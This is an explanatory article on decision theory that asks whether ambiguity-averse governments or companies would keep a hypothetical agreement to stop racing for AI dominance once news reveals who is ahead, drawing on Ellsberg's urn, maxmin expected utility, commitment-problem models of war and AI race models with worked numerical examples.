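# Would ambiguity-averse parties keep an AI settlement after learning who is ahead?

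## What are an ambiguity-averse party and an AI settlement?

In decision theory, a party faces *risk* when it knows the odds of each outcome, as at a roulette wheel, and *ambiguity* when it does not. An ambiguity-averse party, which may be a person, a company or a government, prefers options with known odds to options with unknown odds. In the most widely used model, it judges each option by the least favorable probability estimate it considers plausible. An AI settlement is an agreement in which rivals stop racing for dominance in artificial intelligence in return for a share of the gains. Nobody knows the odds of winning such a race, which gives an ambiguity-averse party a reason to settle. But the parties keep learning about those odds after they sign, and what they learn may remove that reason.

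### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be measured, from uncertainty, which cannot, but for decades it was unclear whether the difference affected how people act. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, a rational person acts as though every event had a definite probability, and an observer could work out those probabilities from enough of the person's bets. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that do not fit this theory.

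His best-known case is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that the player does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The player first chooses between bet I, which pays $100 on red, and bet II, which pays $100 on black, and then between bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, and bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow. People very often choose I over II and IV over III. Both of these bets are attractive because the player knows how many balls win. Thirty balls win under bet I, while anywhere from none to sixty win under bet II. Sixty win under bet IV, while anywhere from thirty to ninety win under bet III.

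No single probability estimate fits both choices if the player always takes the bet with the better chance of winning. Choosing I over II means the player thinks red is more likely than black. Choosing IV over III means the player thinks black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and since yellow is in both, that black is more likely than red. The two choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

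Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues the questions, showed them the conflict with the axioms, and asked whether they wanted to change their answers. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms, but many others stood by their choices, as did Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him.

Later experiments suggest that ambiguity aversion is real but far from universal. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people a version of the three-colour problem in which avoiding ambiguity cost five cents. About a third were ambiguity averse and 42 percent were neutral. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who had divided many budgets among three assets, only one of which had known odds of paying out. They found mild ambiguity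 aversion on average, with large differences between individuals. A model that puts extra weight on the worst case fit better for 43 percent of the subjects, while one with a single fixed set of probabilities fit better for 45 percent. The subjects in both studies were individuals playing for small sums, so the figures are weak evidence about how a government or an AI company would behave.

The urn represents a broader class of situations. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. A party with a lot of information can therefore still face ambiguity if its sources conflict. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a race to build advanced AI involves both. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) gives a business version of the urn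 example. An investor is considering a drug company whose only product is in trials. She has solid evidence of a one-in-three chance that the drug will perform at the regular level, but no evidence about how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad performance.

### Ranking options by their worst case

If players in Ellsberg's position have no single probability estimate, something else must guide them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proposed that the player has too little information to form one prior (a probability estimate held before any news arrives) and so entertains a set of them. The player then values each option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

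V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here f is an option, which yields an outcome in each state of the world, and u is a utility function, which puts a number on how much the party values each outcome. C is the set of priors, and E_p[u(f)] is the average utility of f, weighted by the probabilities in prior p. For each option, the party computes this average under every prior in C and takes the lowest result. It then picks the option whose lowest result is highest, which is why the rule is called maxmin expected utility. If C contains only one prior, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

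For the urn, let $100 have a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0, as in Ellsberg's calculation. Let C contain every prior that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, black any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest.

| Bet | Pays on | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 2 | 2 |
| II | black | 0 | 4 |
| III | red or yellow | 2 | 6 |
| IV | black or yellow | 4 | 4 |

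Bet II does worst if the urn holds no black balls, so the rule values it at 0, against 2 for bet I. Bet III does worst if the urn holds no yellow balls, so the rule values it at 2, against 4 for bet IV. The rule therefore selects I and IV, the common pattern. It avoids the contradiction that arises under any single estimate because it values bets II and III using different priors.

The set C can be narrower. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn of 120 balls in which black is the known colour, with 40 balls, and the player puts the chance of red between 1/4 and 5/12. With a prize worth 1, a bet on black is worth 1/3 and a bet on red 1/4. A bet on red or yellow is worth 2/3, and a bet on black or yellow 7/12. The player again prefers known odds in both pairs, although C now leaves out the most extreme mixtures.

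Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a party chooses as the formula prescribes exactly when it satisfies certainty-independence, uncertainty aversion and some standard axioms. Certainty-independence means that if a party prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with a sure outcome to a mixture of g with the same outcome in the same proportion. Uncertainty aversion means that if a party is indifferent between two options, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. This second axiom reflects the value of hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 under the worst-case rule, but letting a fair coin choose between them is worth 2, because it gives the player a one-in-three chance of winning however the sixty balls divide.

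The worst-case rule is severe as a description of people. It puts all the weight on the worst prior, whereas the subjects Dembo and colleagues studied typically put only slightly more than half of the weight on the worst case. Ellsberg thought that only complete ignorance would justify looking at the worst case alone, and preferred a weighted average of the worst case and the best estimate. With a quarter of the weight on the best estimate (equal chances for all three colours), his four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, and the ranking within each pair is unchanged. The pure worst-case rule is simpler to reason with, and much of the theory of how ambiguity-averse parties respond to news builds on it.

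### Why this is different from disliking risk

A risk-averse person dislikes gambles even when the odds are known, and would take a sure $45 over an even chance of $100. In the formula, the shape of u represents risk aversion by rising more slowly as the prize grows, while the set C represents ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's bets separate the two because all four pay either $100 or nothing. If a player has a single prior and prefers more money to less, no choice of u can make them favour red in the first pair and black in the second.

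A party can be averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk, and vice versa. Suppose someone is averse to ambiguity but values every dollar equally, and so is not averse to risk. They would value a bet that pays $100 on red at $50 if the urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. If the mixture were unknown and their estimates of the chance of red ran from 40 to 60 percent, they would use the lowest estimate and value the same bet at only $40.

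A government might settle because it knows its odds of winning an AI race and cannot bear to lose, or because it does not trust any estimate of those odds. Evidence that narrowed its range of estimates would weaken the second motive but not the first.

### The settlement and the race

The idea of sharing the gains from AI instead of fighting over them owes much to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who proposed it in a 2018 talk and again in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). If AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, a party that now holds half of them would become 1,000 times richer by keeping its half and 1,800 times richer by seizing 90 percent. If value grows with the logarithm of wealth, the larger share adds only about 9 percent to the gain, and trying to seize it risks a conflict that could destroy everything.

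Drexler concedes that the argument depends on viewing the whole expansion as a single decision from today's position, and that it does little to reassure a party that wants power over others. The second concession is serious, because a race offers that kind of power. Still, the argument supplies the basic bargain, in which a party gives up trying to take nearly everything in exchange for a secure and very large share.

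The signatories to an AI settlement could be states or companies. The agreement is hypothetical and would require far more of its members than present-day AI agreements do. *Racing* means continuing to compete for dominance, with a payoff that depends on who turns out to be ahead. A *guaranteed share* is a settlement payoff that is the same whatever the parties' relative capabilities turn out to be. Some settlements would offer no such guarantee. For instance, a contract might pay a party only if its own systems reached a certain standard, so the settlement would carry some of the ambiguity of the race. The guarantee also covers only uncertainty about relative capability. A party might still doubt whether its rival will pay, and a fixed percentage in the agreement would not remove that doubt.

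An invented example shows why ambiguity aversion can help bring about a settlement. Suppose that winning the race has a utility of 100, losing it has a utility of 0, and a guaranteed half share has a utility of 50. (Drexler's reasoning would put the half share much closer to 100, so the example is a hard case for the settlement.) A party that estimates its chance of winning at exactly 55 percent expects a utility of 55 from racing, so it races. An ambiguity-averse party whose estimates run from 30 to 60 percent values the race at its worst case, 30. It values the half share at 50 under every estimate, so it signs, even though some of its estimates favour the race.

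*News of relative capability* is any information about who is ahead, such as a benchmark result, an intelligence report or the release of a rival's new model. It can arrive at any time after the party signs, and it can change the range of estimates that led the party to sign.

### Plans and what becomes of them

A *plan* specifies in advance what a party will do after each piece of news it might receive. For example, one plan is "Stay in the settlement if we turn out to be behind, and stay if we turn out to be ahead."

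*Dynamic consistency* requires that a plan that was best before the news still be best when the time comes to carry it out. If a government's best plan was to stay even after learning that it leads, then it still prefers to stay once it learns this. A government that planned from the start to leave on good news, and then leaves, is also dynamically consistent, because it has kept to its own plan even though it has left its partners. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that economists rely on this principle whenever they treat a series of decisions as one binding choice made at the start. Rivals with no authority above them may have nothing else to hold them to that choice.

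*Consequentialism* has a narrower meaning in this literature than in moral philosophy. After receiving news, a consequentialist party chooses without regard to what would have happened if the news had been different. For example, a consequentialist government that learns it is ahead compares what it would now get from staying in the settlement with what it would now get from racing. It ignores the protection the settlement would have given it if it had been behind.

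Both principles seem sensible, and a party satisfies both if it maximises expected utility and revises its single prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. Ambiguity-averse parties, as Bleichrodt and colleagues explain, generally have to give up one of them. The conflict arises in Ellsberg's urn if someone announces, before the bets pay out, whether the ball is yellow. Hill disputes the usual explanation of the conflict, arguing that theorists have defined dynamic consistency using the news they have in mind rather than the news the party expects.

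Each AI rival would stop racing, relying on the other's intention to keep the settlement. They would form those intentions before knowing who is ahead, so a party that signs today must still be willing to honour the deal after it finds out.

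## Why can news about capabilities break a settlement even without ambiguity?

A party with one definite estimate of its chances may also leave an AI settlement when it learns that it is ahead. It may have signed planning to leave if the news was good enough. Political scientists and economists have studied such departures for decades, and the cause is different from the change of mind that ambiguity aversion can produce.

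### Planned exits and reversals

In the equal-share example, which is invented, one party to a settlement gets 1 from winning a race for dominance, 0 from losing, and a guaranteed 0.5 from honouring the settlement. After signing, it will learn whether it has a technical lead. It gives a probability of 0.45 to learning that it does (the good news, G), and thinks that after G it would win a race with probability 2/3. We assume for now that its partner will stay in the settlement unless the party starts a race.

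The plan "honour unless G, then race" is worth

0.45 × 2/3 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.275 = 0.575

Honouring the settlement whatever happens is worth only 0.5. The plan with an exit is the best available as long as the party expects to win less than half the time after other news. In the table that chance is 4/11, which makes the party's overall chance of winning exactly 1/2.

| Plan | Value before the news |
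|---|---|
| Always honour | 0.5 |
| Race after G, otherwise honour | 0.575 |
| Honour after G, otherwise race | 0.425 |
| Always race | 0.5 |

If the party leaves after G arrives, it makes a *planned exit*, because it wanted from the start to leave on that news. In a *reversal*, the party would act against the plan it had ranked best beforehand, for example by racing after G when it had preferred the plan of staying.

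A party with a single prior that updates by Bayes' rule never reverses its choice of plan, so long as its aims stay the same. The value of a plan is the probability of G times the party's expected payoff after G, plus the probability of other news times its expected payoff after that news. A different choice after G changes only the first term. So if racing is worth 2/3 after G and honouring is worth 1/2, and G has probability 0.45, the plan that includes racing after G was already better before the news, by 0.45 × 1/6 = 0.075.

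An abandoned partner may be unable to tell a planned exit from a reversal, but the two call for different remedies. A party that plans to exit loses 0.075 by binding itself to stay, so it will do so only in exchange for something, such as a matching promise. If a party instead foresees a reversal, it would bind itself without getting anything in return, because it prefers staying but expects to leave unless it is bound.

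### The commitment problem

Suppose that both sides see the news and that a race costs each of them 0.1. After G, the first party expects 0.567 from racing and leaves the settlement. After other news, the partner has a 7/11 chance of winning, so the partner expects 0.536 from racing and leaves. One side or the other therefore always starts a race, and each side's expected payoff is 0.4. Both would get 0.5 if they could bind themselves to the settlement. This is a *commitment problem*: each side would gain from a deal that both kept, but one of them will have a reason to break it, even though neither has changed its mind.

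The standard account comes from research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight even though war is costly, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. He found that rational leaders might still fight because they have private information about their states' strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or because their states cannot commit to a division that both prefer to war.

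His model of preventive war isolates the second problem. In each period, state A makes a demand about how to divide something of value, and state B either accepts or fights. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period onwards with a higher probability, p₂. B attacks immediately if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one. In words, B attacks if its coming decline is large relative to its cost of fighting.

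Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, δ is 0.9, and both the stakes in each period and B's cost of war equal 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to B. Peace would be worth only 3.1 to B even if A gave up everything in the first period, because A would later use its strength to take about 77 percent in every period. A would like to promise to take less, but B has no reason to believe that promise.

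Fearon stresses that the two states agree about their relative power and understand each other's motives perfectly. B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than a later attack. Fearon sees something similar in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. He doubts, however, that this logic produced the war by itself.

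Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict, including preventive war and wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each side could secure for itself by fighting at time t, and let S be the total value of everything they have to divide, now and later. If side 1 is growing stronger, bargaining fails when

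δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > S − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the two parties save by not fighting. The rising party cannot credibly offer its rival anything it will soon be strong enough to take back. If what it can credibly offer is less than the rival can get by fighting today, the rival fights.

For very patient states, the condition for preventive war reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. A rise from 1/2 to 2/3 causes war if fighting would destroy less than a seventh of the stakes.

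In these models the declining side strikes before the shift, whereas in the equal-share example the side that learns it is ahead leaves afterwards. A signatory that expects its partner to pull ahead soon could wait for the partner to leave or race first. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks that a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others, after which nobody could hold it to earlier agreements. Rivals would therefore have a reason to attack before that happened, even if they would happily have accepted a share of the gains. One reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10 percent, partly because reliably destroying a rival's ability to retaliate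 with nuclear weapons is so hard. How serious the commitment problem is depends heavily on who is right, because a leader that still needed trade, allies or protection from retaliation would have much to lose by breaking an agreement.

### News that destroys insurance

A settlement can also serve as insurance. For example, two rivals might be equally likely to end up ahead, with the leader getting 100 and the other nothing. If each values an amount at its square root, an equal split is worth about 7.1 to each and the gamble is worth 5, so both would sign. But if they learn who is ahead before they can sign, the leader no longer has a risk to insure against and refuses to share. Judged before anyone knows who is ahead, the news makes both worse off.

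Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares what early knowledge is worth to one person with what it is worth to everyone. In its example, identical people each expect a corn harvest of 200 units with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. Someone who secretly learned which harvest was coming could profit by trading on it. If everyone learned it together, prices would move but nobody's consumption would change, so the information would be worth nothing to the community.

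Everyone in that example has the same harvest, so they have no insurance to lose. When people's fortunes differ, public news can do harm. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, credit Hirshleifer as one of the first to point out that perfect information can hurt risk-averse people by removing risks they could otherwise have shared.

The timing of news matters less for an AI settlement than for an ordinary insurance policy. Once a policyholder and an insurer have signed an enforceable contract, it still binds them if they both learn the truth. But if the parties to an AI settlement can leave, news that arrives after signing can destroy the insurance it provides, just as news before signing can.

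Public news can also be useful. When Hirshleifer added production to his example, people who knew which harvest was coming could invest in the right crop. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but limits their ability to insure one another. Similarly, a government that learned it was behind in AI might strengthen its defences in time, even though it had lost its chance of an equal share.

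### Contracts that neither side wants to leave

If nobody can enforce an agreement, its terms must give each side a reason to stay. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a contract between a risk-neutral firm and a worker who dislikes risk. Market wages fluctuate, and either side can leave the contract at no cost and deal at the market wage instead. A contract is *self-enforcing* if neither side ever has an incentive to leave.

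In the best such contract, the wage stays the same until someone would otherwise leave. Each market wage has a range of contract wages around it, and the contract wage moves by the smallest amount that brings it into the current range. The worker therefore keeps most of the insurance, and the firm pays only as much extra as it must. Suppose the contract wage is $20 an hour and a boom shifts the range to between $22 and $27. The wage rises to $22. If the range then falls to between $18 and $23, the wage stays at $22.

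A settlement could use the same rule. With a racing cost of 0.1, the first party in the equal-share example can get 0.567 by racing after G, so its share would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.567. Its partner would keep 0.433, well above the 0.233 it could expect from a race. This makes the settlement more durable, but the shares are no longer guaranteed because they depend on who turns out to be ahead.

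Denderski and Stoltenberg study a similar arrangement among small countries whose incomes rise and fall. A country can leave at any time and live on its own income from then on, and it is most tempted to do so when its income is high. Each country also receives a public signal and a private signal about its next income. Countries have a reason to exaggerate their prospects, because a country that would do better on its own gets better terms. More precise public forecasts still weaken insurance in this model, but they also make it easier to find out what each country would accept. If private information is precise enough, this benefit outweighs the harm.

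When the two economists fitted the model to data on 70 countries, they estimated that having countries disclose their private information would improve risk sharing ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund would. AI developers also know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, so the result gives some reason to favour disclosure. But national incomes fluctuate, so a country that does well now may need help later. A party that expects to win an AI race for good has much less reason to keep insuring itself against losing.

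### Does knowing who is ahead make a race safer?

News can also change how dangerous the race outside a settlement would be, and therefore the value of leaving. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a random research capability x, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity between the states.

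The state with the higher performance does not always win. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 percent chance when m is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a state can then greatly improve its chances by sacrificing a little safety.

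Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows only its own, and the more capable states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. In the third, both capabilities are public. States that then discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level choose less safety to get ahead.

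Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In the plotted case, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. It was always at least as safe for the states to know nothing about capabilities as for each to know only its own.

The study has only one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production without demonstrating it. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up rapidly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration in a close contest, also spurred the United States to race.

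Emery-Xu and colleagues did not include an agreement that states could leave, but we can add one using their payoffs. In an extremely decisive race with public capabilities, the leader's expected payoff is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 can expect the full 1, but a leader with a gap of 0.09 can expect only 0.1, because both sides take such risks that disaster is very likely. If a settlement guaranteed each side 0.5, the leader would stay if the gap were below 0.45 and leave if it were larger. So news of a close race could keep a settlement in place, even though it is the most dangerous news for states that are already racing.

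Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the American project was accelerating.

### How large a gap can a pact survive?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, does model an agreement. Two states accumulate AI knowledge over many periods, and one starts ahead. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might yield transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefits to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

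Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives one piece of older knowledge to the laggard, so the gap stays constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets free technology, and both face fewer accidents. The pact is narrower than an AI settlement because only the laggard gives up the race.

Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a pact is easier if the laggard is further behind, since a distant laggard then has little reason to keep racing. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, a pact may require an intermediate gap. In one numerical example, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because at a gap of one the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more the leader feels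 safe enough to stop sharing.

A settlement can be easier to keep when losing would be worse, because a leader with more to lose will share to end the rivalry even with a party that is fairly far behind. When the two researchers reduced the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share at any capability gap.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge with it would work. While the leader pays, the gap keeps growing, and eventually the laggard is no longer a threat worth paying for. The laggard can foresee this and resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that in turn and stop paying sooner, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage until the deal fails. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a breach. Payments do work in some cases, including some where sharing knowledge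 fails.

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons, several of which could have built one within about a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries with the weapons and countries without them, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. The parallel is open to dispute. Stafford and Trager also report one historian's view that the United States never meant the treaty to trade civilian help for a promise to forgo weapons, and some evidence that countries receiving such help became more likely to seek weapons.

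For some parameter values, the pact survives even if the laggard can research in secret, or if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. But in every case, the opening gap is common knowledge. If the parties in the numerical example had signed believing that the gap was two, the leader would want to leave if they then learned it was three, and the laggard would want to leave if they learned it was one.

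### The odds that everyone knows

The parties in these models face uncertainty, but they always assign it definite probabilities. Fearon and Powell give both sides the same probabilities of victory. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model may not know each other's capabilities, but they know the distribution those capabilities are drawn from and how decisive the race is. Stafford and Trager's states share one prior about how far away transformative AI is. Parties with definite probabilities may leave an agreement or refuse to sign one, but they do not act against their own best plans.

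Real governments don't have such figures. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. In the case they plotted, a government that knew only that decisiveness was between 2 and 10 could not tell whether publishing everyone's capabilities would make the race safer or more dangerous.

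## How can a party plan to honour a settlement and then prefer to race?

A party that judges options by their worst case can prefer honouring a settlement to racing, then reverse that preference after receiving news it always knew might come. This can happen without any change in its aims or any error in applying Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff demonstrated this by adding an announcement to their urn of 120 balls. After a ball is drawn, but before the player has to choose a bet, someone reveals whether the ball is yellow. The odds in that urn can also describe an AI settlement.

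### The three-outcome example

In this invented example, the race for dominance in AI can end in three ways: an existing method produces a decisive system, meaning one powerful enough to end the race; a new method produces one; or nobody builds one. The party is sure that an existing method has a 1/3 chance of producing a decisive system. It puts the chance a that a new method does so anywhere between 1/4 and 5/12, which leaves a 2/3 − a chance that nobody builds one.

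The party leads in existing methods and lags in new ones. If it races, it wins when an existing method decides the race and loses when a new one does. Under the settlement, it gives up its lead in existing methods in return for a claim on whatever new methods produce. If nobody builds a decisive system, it does equally well whether it races or settles. A good result has a utility of 1 and a bad result 0.

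| | Existing method decides | New method decides | No decisive system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/3 | a | 2/3 − a |
| Settlement pays | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Racing pays | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before any news, the settlement benefits the party with probability a + (2/3 − a), which is 2/3 whatever a is. Racing benefits it with probability 1 − a, which could be as low as 7/12, so the party prefers the settlement.

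The party also knows that it will soon learn whether a decisive system is coming, but won't learn which method will produce it. If none is coming, both options yield 1, so the choice doesn't matter. Its preference for the settlement therefore amounts to a plan to honour the settlement if a decisive system is coming.

Suppose the party then learns that a decisive system is coming, and applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set, a method called full Bayesian updating. The chance that a new method will decide the race is now a/(1/3 + a), which ranges from 3/7 to 5/9. The chance that an existing method will decide it ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. In the worst case, the settlement is worth 3/7, or about 0.43, and racing is worth 4/9, or about 0.44, so the party leaves the settlement, reversing its original plan. Before the news, it valued the plan of honouring at 2/3 and the plan of racing at 7/12.

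### Why the ranking changes

None of the party's priors, taken alone, supports switching from honouring the settlement to racing. The table gives each option's value under three of these priors, and then its worst case over the whole set.

| Chance of a new method (a) | Settlement before | Racing before | Settlement after | Racing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
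| 5/12 | 2/3 | 7/12 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Worst case | 2/3 | 7/12 | 3/7 | 4/9 |

Racing is better both before and after the news if a, the chance of a new method, is below 1/3, and the settlement is better both times if a is above 1/3. But the party does not judge both options by the same prior. It always judges racing by the prior in which a new method is most likely. Before the news, no prior is worse for the settlement than any other, because a lower chance of a new method means an equally higher chance that nobody builds a decisive system, and the settlement pays in both outcomes. Once the news rules out the second outcome, a low value of a is bad for the settlement, so the party judges the settlement by the lowest value in its range.

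The settlement was attractive because it contained a hedge, and the news removed half of that hedge. The party did not learn that its chances in a race were especially good. Under the middle prior, settling and racing are still exactly equally good.

The same thing can happen to a government that relies on a panel of experts. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe a government that follows its experts when they all agree and otherwise picks the policy with the best worst case. It doesn't know the climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The experts give low sensitivity a 1/3 chance and know nothing about how the rest divides between medium and high. The first policy succeeds if sensitivity is medium or high, so its chance of success is 2/3. The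 second succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and its chance could be as low as 1/3. The government therefore picks the first. If it then learns that sensitivity is not high, the first policy might have no chance, while the second still has at least a 1/3 chance. The government switches to the second, even though no expert has changed which policy they prefer.

The strength of the new preference depends on how much ambiguity there was to begin with. In the three-outcome example, racing leads after the news by only 1/63, or about 0.016, so a party that expected a race to cost it more than that would stay. If the party's range for a extends a distance d on each side of 1/3, the lead is

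d² / (4/9 − d²)

Any range centred on 1/3 therefore produces a reversal, but with a narrow range the preference for racing is so weak that almost any drawback of racing would outweigh it. With the widest possible range, from 0 to 2/3, the lead grows to 1/3, as in the climate example.

### The argument that something has to give

A different way of updating beliefs might not prevent this reversal, even if the party updated wrongly. To see why, suppose that both options pay 0 instead of 1 if nobody builds a decisive system. The settlement now pays only if a new method decides the race, so before the news it is worth 1/4 in the worst case. Racing pays only if an existing method decides the race, so it is worth 1/3, and the party prefers to race from the start. The party's choices in the two versions of the example match the pair that Ellsberg described.

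*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) uses a similar pair of choices to connect the two principles of dynamic choice to Savage's theory. The argument applies to the settlement as follows.

1. Once the party learns that a decisive system is coming, the two versions offer it identical choices. Consequentialism requires it to choose the same option in both.
2. Dynamic consistency requires the party's plan before the news to agree with its choice after the news. Its plan must therefore also be the same in both versions.
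3. The versions differ only in what both options pay if nobody builds a decisive system. So the size of that shared payment must not affect the party's ranking before the news. This is the sure-thing principle, applied to one event.
4. If both principles hold for every event that the party might learn about, the sure-thing principle holds everywhere. Combined with Savage's other axioms, it makes the party an expected-utility maximiser with a single prior, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

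The ambiguity-averse party ranks the settlement first in one version and racing first in the other, which contradicts step 3. So it must break one of the principles in at least one version, however it updates its beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that the best-known updating methods, including maximum likelihood, produce a reversal in one version or the other.

Savage used the name "sure-thing principle" more loosely. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explain that he introduced it as an informal idea about dominance and used it to motivate two of his formal axioms. The axiom in step 3 is his P2. Informally, the principle is that a party that would prefer an option if an event happened, and would also prefer it if the event did not happen, should prefer it without knowing whether the event happened.

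Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related, starting from weak and intuitive axioms. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, summarise the result as an equivalence between Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency that holds, under some technical conditions, when the news identifies one of several non-overlapping events. The announcement in the three-outcome example is news of this kind.

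A related result assumes less about how the party values gambles. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, replaced the sure-thing principle in Savage's axioms with dynamic consistency. A party that satisfies these axioms need not maximise expected utility, but, as Bleichrodt and colleagues explain, it must still act as though every event had a definite probability, which rules out Ellsberg's choices.

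The conflict also arises under rules other than the worst-case rule. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) studied a model in which a party gives weight to all of its priors, and found that this model too satisfies both principles only under a special condition. Siniscalchi gives an example with no ambiguity. A player bets on the draw of one of 100 numbered balls, each equally likely, and distorts these known probabilities when valuing the bet. This player also makes a plan and then prefers to break it. So removing all ambiguity about the race would not guarantee that a party kept to its plans, unless the party also treated known odds as expected utility requires.

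### Which premise to give up

Theorists who want to keep ambiguity aversion reject different parts of the argument. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, as the economist Mark Machina had urged in 1989. Their party takes its original plan into account when it updates, so it can make different choices in the two versions even though its remaining payoffs are the same. Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. His party accepts that its preferences will change and chooses with that in mind.

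Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both principles but apply them only to a fixed event tree, which lists in advance what the party might learn and when. Keeping both also requires the party's set of priors to be what they call rectangular. The set in the three-outcome example is not rectangular for the announcement the party expects, so their theory rules out the party's starting preferences.

The argument also assumes that a party values a plan only by its payoff in each outcome, so that signing a settlement and later honouring it is equivalent to a single bet with the same payoffs. Theorists call this assumption *reduction*. A party that cared about when it learned things, as well as what it finally received, could reject it. Hanany and Klibanoff identify two models of this kind, by the economists Wang and Hayashi, but object that such a party treats uncertainty differently at different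 times, which is hard to justify if time itself does not matter to the decision.

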